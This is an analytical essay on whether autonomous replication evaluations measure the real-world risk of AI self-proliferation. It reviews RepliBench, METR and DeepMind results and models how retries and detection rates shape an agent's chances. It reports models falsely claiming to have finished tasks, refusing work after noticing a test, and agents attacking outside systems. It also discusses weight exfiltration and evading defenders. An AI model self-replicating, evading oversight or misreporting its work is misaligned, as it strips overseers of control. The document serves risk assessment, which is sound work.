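# Do autonomous replication evaluations capture the real-world risk of AI self-proliferation?

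## What self-proliferation is and what a test of it would have to show

Self-proliferation is the spread of an AI system's copies outside human control. The concern is about language models, the technology behind chatbots, when they are joined to software that lets them run commands on a computer, browse websites, send messages and read the results. That software is called a scaffold, or sometimes a harness, and a model with its scaffold is an agent. A model consists of weights, the numbers produced by training, and anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run it. Since 2023, AI companies, independent evaluators and a British government institute have tested parts of what an agent would need to support itself and multiply without human help. Researchers call the ability to do this autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). An ARA evaluation measures ability under test conditions,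 so using its score to judge the danger of self-proliferation in the real world requires an inference.

Suppose an agent runs unsupervised on a rented server and earns money from small programming jobs on an online marketplace. It uses the money to rent a second server with the specialised chips that a large model needs, copies its weights and scaffold there, and starts the copy. The agents now have two servers to pay for. Then the hosting company notices something odd about one account and suspends it. The population survives if the remaining agent finds another host and keeps earning, and if its own copies can later do the same. The attempt could also have ended much earlier if a client had refused to pay, the marketplace had asked for proof of identity, a bank had frozen a transfer, or a copy had crashed and never restarted.

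### Definitions with and without an escape

The definition of ARA comes from ARC Evals, the organisation now called METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, count a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
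- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights and scaffold on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

The list doesn't require the system to break out of its developer's computers. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape out because they wanted the threshold to bound the risk even if someone has already leaked or stolen the weights. In that case the model doesn't need to escape, and whoever has the weights can fine-tune it (train it further) to bring out abilities that the developer's version never showed. Kinniment and colleagues cared about the threshold because a model that passes it becomes much harder to assess in other respects. An evaluator would have to consider what the model might do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, which could fine-tune themselves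 or commit ordinary crimes, such as blackmail, on a very large scale.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) drew the boundary differently in *RepliBench*, its set of test tasks for replication. It adapted fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an unwanted event and work back to the conditions needed for it to occur. AISI identified four capabilities: obtaining the model's weights from a controlled environment, replicating onto new computers, obtaining the money or computing power to run copies, and persistence, which means keeping access to those computers and evading human control for extended periods. AISI's list therefore includes both escaping and overcoming opposition, which the 2023 list covers only indirectly, through the ability to change strategy. A model could meet the 2023 definition even if it failed every one of AISI's tasks on obtaining weights.

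Some researchers use a much narrower notion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines *self-replication* as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself, with weights, code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. The agent need not earn anything, so a model that copies itself between machines that somebody else pays for has self-replicated in this sense without having shown ARA. News reports do not always distinguish the two. However, Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports some researchers' argument that the ability to make a copy does not in itself make a system dangerous, and that autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools or networks matter far more.

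### Ability, inclination and growth

A model's ability to replicate (capability) and its tendency to try (propensity) need different tests. Kinniment and colleagues measured capability and tried to exclude propensity. When a model refused a step, a human overseer rewrote the refusal as a statement of willingness and let the model continue. In one run, in which the agent had to steal a consenting student's login details, overseers did this ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions. *PropensityBench* (2025) instead measures the tendency to self-proliferate, with seven risk categories that include self-duplication and evading detection.

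AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect RepliBench score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to spontaneously. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying that there was "not yet evidence" of spontaneous attempts, a statement based on data from 2025. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites the economist Samuel Hammond, who distinguishes an AI that merely misbehaves, as in this case, from a "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. By that distinction, the incident is evidence that agents will overstep their limits in pursuit of a task,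 but only weak evidence that they would set out to operate independently.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) adds opportunity to the pair and assesses the three separately. It covers rogue deployments inside the large AI companies, meaning sets of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

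A model's propensity to replicate matters less when a person wants the copies to spread. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes agents that replicate on their own initiative from AI worms, which are self-replicating agents that humans release deliberately. The human behind a worm supplies the motive, so the only relevant propensity is the model's tendency to refuse. Capability tests therefore bear on both threats, while evidence that a model shows no tendency to spread is reassuring only about agents that replicate on their own initiative.

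Making a copy is also a much smaller achievement than sustaining a population of copies. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, express the difference in a small model adapted from population biology. Let N be the number of active agents, q the chance that one agent's attempt to add more agents succeeds, κ the average number that a success adds, and μ the fraction of the population that disappears in the time τ that an attempt takes. Agents disappear when they run out of computing budget, lose access, or meet a defender who detects them or shuts them down. If they all work independently, then

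τ · dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

and the population grows only when q is greater than μ/κ. Some invented numbers make the point clearer. If each success adds two agents and a tenth of the population disappears per round, attempts need to succeed a little more than 5% of the time. If defenders remove half the population per round, the figure rises to 25%. So a success rate that looks poor on a benchmark could sustain growth where nobody is defending, and a respectable one could lead to extinction where somebody is. A benchmark can at best estimate q. AISI's suite includes a task in which the copy has to repeat the replication itself, which is closer to what matters, but the loss rate μ depends on defenders whom a simulation mostly leaves out.

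When agents pool their work, the chance of success can rise with N. Crawley and Tanaka show that a critical population size can then appear, below which a group shrinks and above which it grows, although no individual agent has become more capable. Tests on one agent or a handful would miss this threshold. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that their model is a toy. It favours growth by assuming that computers and credentials never run short and that the fraction lost stays constant as the population grows, although a larger population is presumably easier to notice.

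### Where the agent starts

The obstacles an agent faces depend on how it comes to be running outside anyone's control. A closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, would have to self-exfiltrate, meaning copy its own weights out of the systems of the organisation that holds them. The people guarding those systems know what they are protecting and can monitor the model before it makes any attempt. AISI's tasks on obtaining weights concern this case.

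That barrier does not exist for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. A person can start the agent on an ordinary machine, either intending it to spread or through carelessness. AISI notes in its full *Frontier AI Trends Report* that users can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring, and that developers cannot patch a weakness in weights they no longer host. Someone who steals a closed model's weights is in much the same position. AISI also estimated, from data up to the third quarter of 2025, that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months in general capability. If that lag holds, an ability that only closed models have today should reach open ones within a year, and security at the leading companies would do little to prevent it.

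An agent can also multiply without copying its weights. It copies only its scaffold, a small program that can run on a cheap server and query a model the developer still hosts through an API (an interface that lets one program use another's service). Kinniment and colleagues built their test agents this way, with scaffolds that called GPT-4 or Claude. Such an agent needs no specialised chips, but it has to pay the model's provider for every step, and the provider can monitor the account and close it. Crawley and Tanaka list a criminal variant in which agents run on stolen API keys.

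A single score cannot cover all of these cases. Failure at weight exfiltration is good evidence about the risk from a closed model in a well-guarded company, but it doesn't tell us about the risk from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. An agent that depends on an API can pass a task on renting servers and still stop running if the API provider closes its account.

### How a test can mislead

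External validity is the degree to which a test result holds outside the conditions of the test. Most ARA evaluations run in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), often with simulated outside services, and this can make their results overstate or understate the real-world risk.

A test overstates the risk when it removes obstacles that an agent would meet in the world. In 2023, agents often failed to open accounts with web services, so for most tasks Kinniment and colleagues gave them account credentials to see how they managed the remaining steps. AISI uses simulated payment processors and cloud providers where it can. It acknowledges that its tasks are simplified versions of the real actions. A real replicator would also have to complete several such actions in sequence, undetected. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it noted that agents generally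 do better on software benchmarks than in messier settings. They could solve many hour-long coding problems and still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR expected replication to require far more reliability than that task, because law enforcement and fraud prevention teams would be trying to stop the agent.

A test can understate what a model can do for two main reasons. One is that the test blocks a route that exists in the real world. In the 2023 study, overseers generally intercepted messages to real people, and in one run an overseer ended a browsing session when the agent met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. The agent tried other approaches and failed the task. That run doesn't show what it would have done with a paid human helper. The other reason is weak elicitation, which means the evaluators did not draw out the model's full ability.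 After two weeks of concentrated work on a scaffold for hacking tasks, AISI raised one model's success rate by nearly ten percentage points, and its best scaffold matched the 25% success rate of an unoptimised one with about 13% of the computing budget. AISI often cannot fine-tune the models it tests and does not always build a special scaffold. Models may also hold back. AISI saw some claim to have finished tasks they had not attempted, and others refuse once they noticed that the environment was simulated.

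METR's conclusions depend heavily on elicitation. Kinniment and colleagues warned in 2023 that their results put no upper bound on the risk from a model, since better scaffolds or fine-tuning could turn it into a more dangerous agent. In 2025, METR treated its benchmark results as a rough upper bound on real-world capability. By then it had gained experience of how deployed agents behave, and for that year's evaluation it tried alternative scaffolds and reviewed failed runs by hand. OpenAI had also assured METR that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this independently, so the upper bound depends on OpenAI's assurance being true as well as on METR's own checks.

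One evaluation can contain both errors, for instance by giving the agent an account and forbidding it an accomplice, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Which error matters depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. To rule out replication, the evaluator reasons that it requires a certain task, that the model cannot do the task, and that the model therefore cannot replicate. This is an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe in some respect because it lacks the ability to cause the harm. Easy conditions do not weaken it, because a model that fails with an account would hardly succeed without one, and Kinniment and colleagues deliberately chose tasks they believed to be easier than ARA. The argument fails if the test understates the model's ability, or if the model could replicate without doing the task. AISI accordingly claims only that, if its view of what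 replication requires is right, models that cannot do all its tasks *likely* cannot replicate.

An evaluator who wants to show that a model has a capability must instead worry that the tests overstate it. An agent that passes every component test might still be unable to combine the steps while covering its own costs and facing defenders who respond, and AISI does not claim that such an agent could do this. Failures on these tests are therefore more informative than successes. As models begin to pass, their scores stop being good evidence that they can't self-proliferate well before they become good evidence that they can, and a model can stay between those two points for some time. AISI proposes developing end-to-end evaluations in realistic security environments, which it expects to be difficult because real systems are so complex. No test can be completely realistic, because an agent that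 earned money from strangers, rented real servers and outlasted real defenders during the test would already have self-proliferated.

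## What the test suites ask of a model and how models have scored

In 2023, ARC Evals ran the first ARA evaluation, testing four agents once each on twelve tasks. The agents completed the task in nine of the 48 runs, according to the results table published by Kinniment and colleagues. By the summer of 2025, two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time on part of the suite that AISI had built for a similar purpose. These results are not directly comparable, because AISI uses different tasks and scoring, and it simulates services that ARC Evals' agents used for real. Comparisons within a single suite are more reliable, but they measure only the ability to do that suite's tasks.

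### Twelve tasks in 2023

ARC Evals chose tasks of widely varying difficulty. The easier ones included finding a password on a computer, listing the ten most-read articles on the BBC's website, and looking up how many valid votes Austrians cast in their 2022 presidential election. Other tasks included creating a Bitcoin wallet, making a phone call through Twilio (a service that lets programs place calls), finding two recently hired employees of a company and their email addresses, and counting the dogs in a photograph. The evaluators expected agents to count the dogs by finding image-recognition software or giving the job to a person.

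Three tasks came closer to replication. The agent had to install the open-source language model GPT-J on a server rented from Amazon, write a new language model agent, and make sure its own scaffold would restart after a crash or reboot. The two hardest tasks were obtaining a student's university login with a deceptive email and fine-tuning a model to handle longer texts. Kinniment and colleagues thought these were nearly as difficult as ARA itself.

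Each task came with written instructions for the agent and for the human overseers. The overseers' instructions covered how to prepare the environment, which actions to intercept, what to simulate, and what counted as complete or partially complete. The agent worked with real websites and Amazon's real servers, but the overseers simulated the people it contacted. If it emailed the student, they would redirect the message to themselves and reply as the student.

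The agent's own software was partly a stand-in too. Each agent's scaffold ran outside the virtual machine (a simulated computer) that the agent controlled, so the evaluators put a dummy scaffold inside it for the restart task. One agent, which used Anthropic's model Claude, wrote a restart script based on a wrong guess about where the dummy was. It then tested the script with a command that would stop a process with "scaffolding" in its name. Kinniment and colleagues point out that the command would have terminated the agent if the real scaffold had been inside the machine, as it would be for an agent running on its own server.

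All four agents found the password. Two made the phone call, two found the Austrian figure and one listed the right articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, although one got partway through installing GPT-J. The most successful agent completed four tasks. It used the released version of GPT-4, had a web browser and could pass subtasks to new agents.

That agent took more than a hundred actions across more than a dozen subtasks in its attempt at the deceptive email. Its overall plan was sensible, but it researched a different person with the target's name, and its copy of the university's login page was unconvincing because it worked from a written summary of the original. It then tried to get the page hosted. A security check deterred it at the first hosting company, and at the second it repeatedly clicked the wrong part of the company's web page until the run ended.

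Other runs ended in similar ways. One agent created a Bitcoin wallet but could not work out how to access the wallet's credentials. Others invented results, or concluded that a password was wrong when the error was in their own code. Agents that delegated work often forgot to pass on the account details the other agent needed. One of the four agents got stuck in a repetitive loop in more than half of the tasks it did not finish.

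Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of ARA. The results support this well, since most of the failures occurred before the agents had met much resistance from the outside world. But better software might fix failures of this kind. The evaluators wanted reproducible behaviour, so they ran every model at temperature 0, where it always picks its most probable next word. They noted that small changes to this setting might affect the repetitive loops. Each agent also had only one attempt at each task, so an agent that got stuck could not start again.

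Fine-tuning also seemed to help. The released GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version, although OpenAI had trained it further to be helpful and harmless, with no known aim of improving replication. Kinniment and colleagues therefore said they could not give good assurance about the next generation of models (those with roughly 100 times the effective computing power) unless developers also ran evaluations during training.

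### Partial credit at Google DeepMind

When nearly every run fails, pass-or-fail scoring shows little about how close a model came. Google DeepMind's 2024 suite, which Phuong and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, has two finer measures. The suite has ten challenges, including setting up an open-source language model on a cloud server and installing a Bitcoin wallet, which is the easiest. Google used the suite again in *Gemma 2* (2024), its technical report on a family of open-weight models.

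The first finer measure divides the challenges into 45 milestones, intermediate steps that the evaluators test individually. The second is how much information, in bits, an expert would have to supply for the model to complete every challenge. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so picking the right option out of 1,024 takes ten bits. The lowest total in Google's results was 11,046 bits, enough to store about 1,400 characters of plain text at the common rate of eight bits per character.

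| Model | Challenges completed end to end | Challenges with every milestone passed | Milestones passed | Expert bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 16 of 45 | 13,026 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 25 of 45 | 11,046 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 22 of 45 | 12,462 |

No model completed any challenge from start to finish, including the Bitcoin wallet challenge. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed more than half of the milestones, including every milestone in two challenges, but completed neither of those challenges. This is direct evidence that a model can pass every step of a task without being able to complete the whole task.

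The two finer measures also show different rates of progress. From Gemini 1.0 Ultra to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the number of milestones passed rose by more than half, while the help needed from an expert fell by only 15%, probably because the newer model learned steps that had needed little help. If so, a milestone count overstates the progress of a model that still fails the hard steps, and expert bits better measure how much is missing. Expert bits presumably take more work to measure, since someone has to work out what an expert would need to contribute.

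Google had reached a similar conclusion before this suite appeared. *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, describes testing agents on difficult tasks relevant to acquiring resources and improving themselves, citing ARC Evals' work. The agents did not come close to succeeding on most of the tasks.

None of these early tests required a model to copy itself. A comparison in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) sets out what the evaluators used instead:

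- Google DeepMind's agents had to get access to Google's cloud, start a server there, and install Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, together with natbot, an open-source agent that operates a web browser.
- ARC Evals used Amazon's cloud and GPT-J.
- OpenAI's tasks included a Bitcoin wallet, installing Mistral-7B in a container (an isolated software environment on an existing machine), and setting up a program that relays requests to a model. They did not include moving an agent's scaffold.

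Evaluators have good reason to use a small substitute model, since a developer that guards its weights will not want to give them to an agent for a test, and a small model costs less to run. But a small model is also easier to move and start than a large one, so success with Mistral-7B would not have shown that Gemini or GPT-4 could install a copy of itself. Their failures with Mistral-7B do indicate that they could not have installed themselves either, provided that the evaluators had elicited the models' full abilities.

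*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* disputes that proviso. It argues that the earlier evaluations drew out too little of the models' ability, and that secrecy about scaffolds and task settings made it hard to determine why. ARC Evals had indeed kept its agents' code private. In the paper's own tests, 11 of 32 systems, all with open-weight models, copied themselves, but on a local network with login details that the researchers supplied. This result is a serious reason to doubt that the 2024 models were incapable of installing a copy, but it isn't evidence about whether they could have paid for the server.

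### RepliBench's twenty families

AISI thought existing tests covered only some aspects of replication, such as copying weights between machines or deploying a basic successor. To build RepliBench, it broke each of the four capabilities in its fault tree into smaller parts until it reached ones it could test. This produced 20 task families, with variants of different difficulty. AISI gives the number of individual tasks as 86 in one place in its announcement and 65 in another, without explaining the difference.

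AISI has described five of the families. In one, the agent signs up for an account with Amazon's cloud service, and the verification emails and texts are simulated. In another, the agent faces a simple know-your-customer (KYC) check, which banks and exchanges use to establish who a customer is. In the weight exfiltration family, the agent has to get a model's weights to another server past security measures of varying strength, including encryption.

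The remaining two tasks concern what happens after the agent has somewhere to run. "Recursive replication" requires the agent to deploy a copy, with weights and a working scaffold, on a network of machines, and then tests whether the copy can do the same. A test that checked only whether the copy starts up and answers a message could miss that it lacks something it needs to reproduce. "Command and control" requires the agent to build software that lets one machine direct others. The agent works to a fixed specification, so the task measures engineering skill, whereas a real replicator would first have to decide what kind of network could survive attempts to dismantle it.

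AISI tested seven leading models and reported pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best model's pass@10 was above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine families on the hardest variants. This standard is lenient compared with the single attempt that agents had in 2023. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on about 7% of them has a pass@10 of 50%.

The models did best where the interface was well defined. They could navigate the websites of computing providers, choose suitably sized servers and handle cryptocurrency transactions. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed the KYC task completely, and they struggled to set up robust, lasting deployments from scratch and to get weights past the more realistic defences.

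AISI's inability argument rests on the tasks that models fail, so the five families below the line mattered most to it. But some of that evidence was already weaker by the time AISI published the results. Better image generators had come out since it ran the tests, and it expected later models to do substantially better at the KYC task.

### From under 5% to over 60%

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers results on the same suite over a longer period. It reports that the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5% on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models had passed 60%. AISI was founded only in November 2023, so it must have tested the oldest models retrospectively, which is helpful because it allows old and new models to be compared on the same tasks.

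Accounts of the rise tend to omit that it was measured on only 11 evaluations. AISI's executive summary describes it as a rise on "our self-replication evaluations", and Transformer reported it in much the same words. AISI says the 11 cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it and persisting there. The list does not mention money, although that may come under obtaining computing power. The figures do not show whether performance on the other nine has risen as fast.

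An average also doesn't show which tasks a model can do. In the third quarter of 2025, the five top-scoring models were best at getting computing power and money but struggled to replicate onto new machines and to keep access to them. AISI had found the same pattern in its first results, published that spring. A model needs those weaker skills to turn a rented server into a lasting population of copies, but it could raise its average a good deal by getting better at the early stages.

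Given how much its tasks simplify the real ones, AISI judged that the models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". That judgement applies to the models of 2025, and scores showed no sign of levelling off. On AISI's software tasks that take a person at least an hour, the best models' success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025. Much of RepliBench consists of running servers, writing scripts and dealing with errors, so models released since then have probably improved on it too. AISI does not appear to have published RepliBench scores for them.

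### Whole sequences under easier conditions

Other researchers have since focused on self-replication in the narrow sense, which leaves out earning money. For example, the 2026 edition of Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes self-replication as one of five areas of risk.

*SOCK* (2025) is a benchmark that tests replication and persistence through a computer's command line and grades each on a scale of levels. It counts copying a file within one computer as self-replication, along with copying to a neighbouring machine, which it treats as much harder and more relevant to risk. Eight models together succeeded on 65% of model-task pairings, and none got beyond level 2 for either replication or persistence. The 65% is not directly comparable with AISI's figure of just over 60%, because the two measure different things. A high score on *SOCK* may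 come in good part from the simpler kinds of copying, and the benchmark's tasks do not include opening accounts or getting money.

In 2026, two groups tested whether a model could complete a chain of copying. One of them, the security research group Palisade Research, also had agents break into the machines they copied themselves to. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the success rate against test computers with weak defences rose from 6% to 81% in a year.

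The other test came from a developer, Anthropic, which published a study on 12 October 2026 by William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of its Frontier Red Team, a group that looks for dangerous abilities in AI models. Zhou and Freeman asked whether a model could spread among cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes, whose security is often poor. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) describes two separate experiments.

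In one test on real hardware, Zhou and Freeman spread a model with 26 billion parameters (weights) across fifteen TV boxes that cost about $55 each. It ran, but at only 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a word or a piece of one, so a reply of a hundred tokens would take more than four minutes. The test showed that a fairly large model can run on such devices, but not that the model could install itself on them.

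The second experiment tested whether models could spread across a network of eight emulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials. The devices required no authentication, so breaking in was trivial, and Anthropic therefore calls the result an upper bound on real-world success. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that no other open-weight model in the study completed the full evaluation.

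The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but struggled with the whole sequence. Anthropic says that "the floor and the ceiling" do not yet cross, apparently meaning that no model small enough to fit on the devices is good enough to spread. It expects small models to reach the necessary ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. That forecast is about performance on Anthropic's own simplified test, so even if it proves right, such models might not be able to spread through networks with working security.

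These experiments fix one weakness of RepliBench by requiring the steps to work together. But they also leave out difficulties that RepliBench includes, since a model that takes over an unprotected TV box never has to open an account, pass an identity check or pay a bill. Anthropic itself mentions other forms replication could take, including a model breaking into data centres or scamming people for computing credits. Success on eight emulated devices is very little evidence of whether a model could do either.

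The table sets the suites side by side. Dates are those of the results, or of publication where the test date is unclear.

| Suite | Date | What is real | What is simulated or substituted | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals' pilot tasks, from Kinniment and colleagues | 2023 | Websites, Amazon's cloud, a phone service | Replies from people; the agent's own scaffold in the restart task | One agent completed 4 of 12 tasks |
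| Google DeepMind's self-proliferation tasks, from *Gemma 2* | 2024 | Google's cloud | A small open-weight model and a simple agent in place of the system under test | 0 of 10 challenges end to end; 25 of 45 milestones |
| RepliBench, from AISI | Spring 2025 | Work on computers inside a sandbox | Outside services where possible, including payment processors and cloud providers; people | Pass@10 above 50% in 15 of 20 families, and in 9 of 20 on the hardest variants |
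| Eleven RepliBench evaluations, from AISI | Summer 2025 | As above | As above | Success rate above 60% for two models |
| *SOCK* | September 2025 | Command-line operations | A controlled environment in place of outside machines | Level 2 for replication and for persistence |
| Anthropic's spreading test, from La Nouvelle Tribune | October 2026 | The model's own planning and commands | Eight emulated devices without authentication | GLM-5.2 reached all eight in 4 of 5 trials |

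## From scores on separate tasks to the chance of the whole sequence

Replication in the real world would be one continuous effort, but most test suites score its stages separately. RepliBench's headline results are pass@10 scores. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all ten fail with probability (1 − p)^10, so

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

and a pass@10 of 50% corresponds to p = 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 6.7%.

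Suppose replication has four links, one for each capability in AISI's fault tree, and an agent has a pass@10 of 50% at every link. If it gets a single try at each, it completes the sequence with probability 0.067^4, or about 2 in 100,000. This figure and the ones derived from it below illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of what any real model could do.

Even the 6.7% is uncertain. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that pass@k requires independent attempts and a number of runs that is reasonably large compared with k. For most results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI ran each task ten times per model. Ten is the minimum for an unbiased estimate of pass@10, as *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves. With exactly ten runs, the standard estimate for a task is 100% if any run succeeds and 0 otherwise. A task with a true success rate of 6.7% per run would score 0 half the time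 and 100% the other half. RepliBench averages only three or four tasks per family, so with ten runs per task, a family's score could change a good deal if AISI tested the same model again.

### Retries and the chance of detection

An agent outside a test can usually try again after a failure, so 2 in 100,000 would be a poor forecast. What limits the number of tries is that somebody may notice. Let d be the chance that defenders catch the agent after a failed attempt and stop it for good. On each attempt the agent succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) it fails unnoticed and is back where it started. If L is its chance of eventually getting through the link, then

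L = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)L

which gives

L = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

The table applies this to the same agent, with p = 0.067 at each of the four links.

| Chance d of detection after a failure | One link | Four links, keeping earlier progress | Four links, starting over after any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 88% | 59% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 3% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.02% | 0.004% |

If the agent keeps its earlier progress, its chance of completing the sequence ranges from better than even to 1 in 4,000, although its benchmark scores are the same in every row. The chance d matters about as much as p. In the middle row, doubling p raises the four-link chance from 3% to 14%, and halving d raises it to 12%. The formula also assumes that defenders never notice a success. If they noticed and stopped half of the successes as well, the 0.02% in the bottom row would fall by a factor of 16.

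ARA tests mostly measure p and leave d out. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, writes that the hacking puzzles evaluators have traditionally used represent defensive monitoring poorly, among other weaknesses, and describes AISI's move to simulated networks with defensive tools. AISI has also had models look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its own systems that had the same detection tools as the real ones. Evaluators could estimate d in a setting like that, at least for one kind of defender.

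The measured p can also vary for the same model. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that measured ability changes when evaluators let an agent use more computing power before stopping it. A replicator would pay for its own computing power, so its p would depend partly on how much money it had.

One way to deal with these gaps is to ask for a judgement, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does for cyberattacks. Respondents get a prompt describing the hardest benchmark task that a model can solve consistently. They then estimate how often attackers with access to the model would succeed at a particular step against a particular target, allowing for real-world friction, and must include a minimum and a maximum. Doing the same for replication would require a similar judgement about d, based on much less evidence.

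### What a failure costs

The last two columns of the table differ only in what the agent loses when it fails. An agent that can't get a server to work may still have its money and its other accounts. If the hosting company deletes the only machine the agent runs on, the agent may have nothing left. Real failures presumably lie between these extremes.

What failed runs imply about an agent's chance of finishing a whole task depends on how many attempts it gets and whether it keeps its progress after a failure. In Google DeepMind's 2024 suite, two Gemini models each failed all ten runs at each of the four milestones in a task called "Implement paper". Phuong and colleagues calculated an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in one trial. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses the same forty failures per model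 to calculate how many attempts an agent could make before we could no longer claim, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing was at most 1%. Each try at a milestone counts as one attempt. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if it keeps its progress.

Their calculation assumes that the test's prepared starting points were at least as easy as the situations an agent would reach on its own, and that the agent cannot skip or work around a milestone. Even if both assumptions hold, failing every run is weak evidence that an agent would fail when it can keep retrying. An agent with a 6.7% success rate at each of four milestones would have about a one in sixteen chance of failing all forty runs. The same agent would have a 59% chance of completing the sequence if it kept its progress after each failure and defenders caught only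 one failure in a hundred.

### Failures that go together

Repeated attempts by the same model are often far from independent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian. When one model attempted the same task repeatedly, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Evidently, a given model can do some tasks but not others of similar length.

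In the extreme case, a model always solves half the tasks in a family and never solves the rest. Its pass@10 and its single-attempt success rate are then both 50%, because retrying never helps. If its successes at the four links are unrelated, it completes the sequence about 6% of the time, whatever d is. So 6.7% is the lowest single-attempt rate consistent with a pass@10 of 50%, and the retry formula overstates how much retrying helps. Compared with the table, this kind of correlation lowers the agent's chance from 59% to 6% against careless defenders and raises it from 0.02% to 6% against vigilant ones.

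The links can also succeed or fail together. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which one hidden factor decides the outcome of every attempt, so a sequence of two milestones is as likely to succeed as either milestone alone. The factor might be whether the scaffold can handle web pages, or whether the model refuses the task. In the extreme case, where one such factor decided all four links, the chance of the whole sequence would be 50%. An evaluator who has only four separate scores can't distinguish these cases, because no run covers more than one link.

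Learning complicates retries further. Each test run normally starts from the same clean state, but an agent in the world is affected by its earlier failures. It may have learned from an error message or left an account under suspicion. If the agent learned enough from each failure to double its success rate on the next try, the 3% in the middle row of the table would become 34%. Defenders learn too, and a fraud team that has seen one failed attempt knows better what to look for in the next.

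A different approach extrapolates from the length of the whole job instead of estimating each step separately. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model completes it at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at one in sixteen four-hour tasks, and would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute. If this held for replication, an agent that had to keep itself running for weeks would have almost no chance unless it could recover from its mistakes.

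Ord has since changed his mind. Zhao quotes him as concluding that the chance of failure "systematically" declines as a task goes on, which would make long sequences more feasible. Zhao argues that the data cannot support this conclusion, because a mixture of easier and harder tasks, each with a constant failure rate, produces the same curve. Zhao instead compares repeated runs of the same tasks. Under assumptions that the data can't verify, the older release of METR's data suggests that the failure rate rises during a task for five frontier models, while the result for the newer release depends on how METR obtained its human times. So for now, time horizons don't reliably avoid the problem of combining links.

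### From one copy to a growing population

Even if one agent is unlikely to complete the sequence, at least one success can be likely when many agents try. If a hundred agents each have an independent 3% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. The real figure would probably be lower, because copies of the same model would share its weaknesses and a defender who found one copy could look for the others. That figure is also hard to estimate from a small test. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) finds that the standard methods of extrapolating from a few attempts to a very large number have statistical flaws that reduce their accuracy, especially when data are scarce.

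Completing the sequence once is not enough for copies to spread, because each copy must make more than one lasting successor, on average, before it is shut down. Epidemiologists use the same condition to judge whether an outbreak will grow. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, an agent adds κq others per round and lasts 1/μ rounds on average, so the condition is that q exceeds μ/κ. Crawley and Tanaka count a new member only if it is active and can help to add others, which excludes copied weights sitting on a server. Agents could also add a member by recruiting an AI system that is already running.

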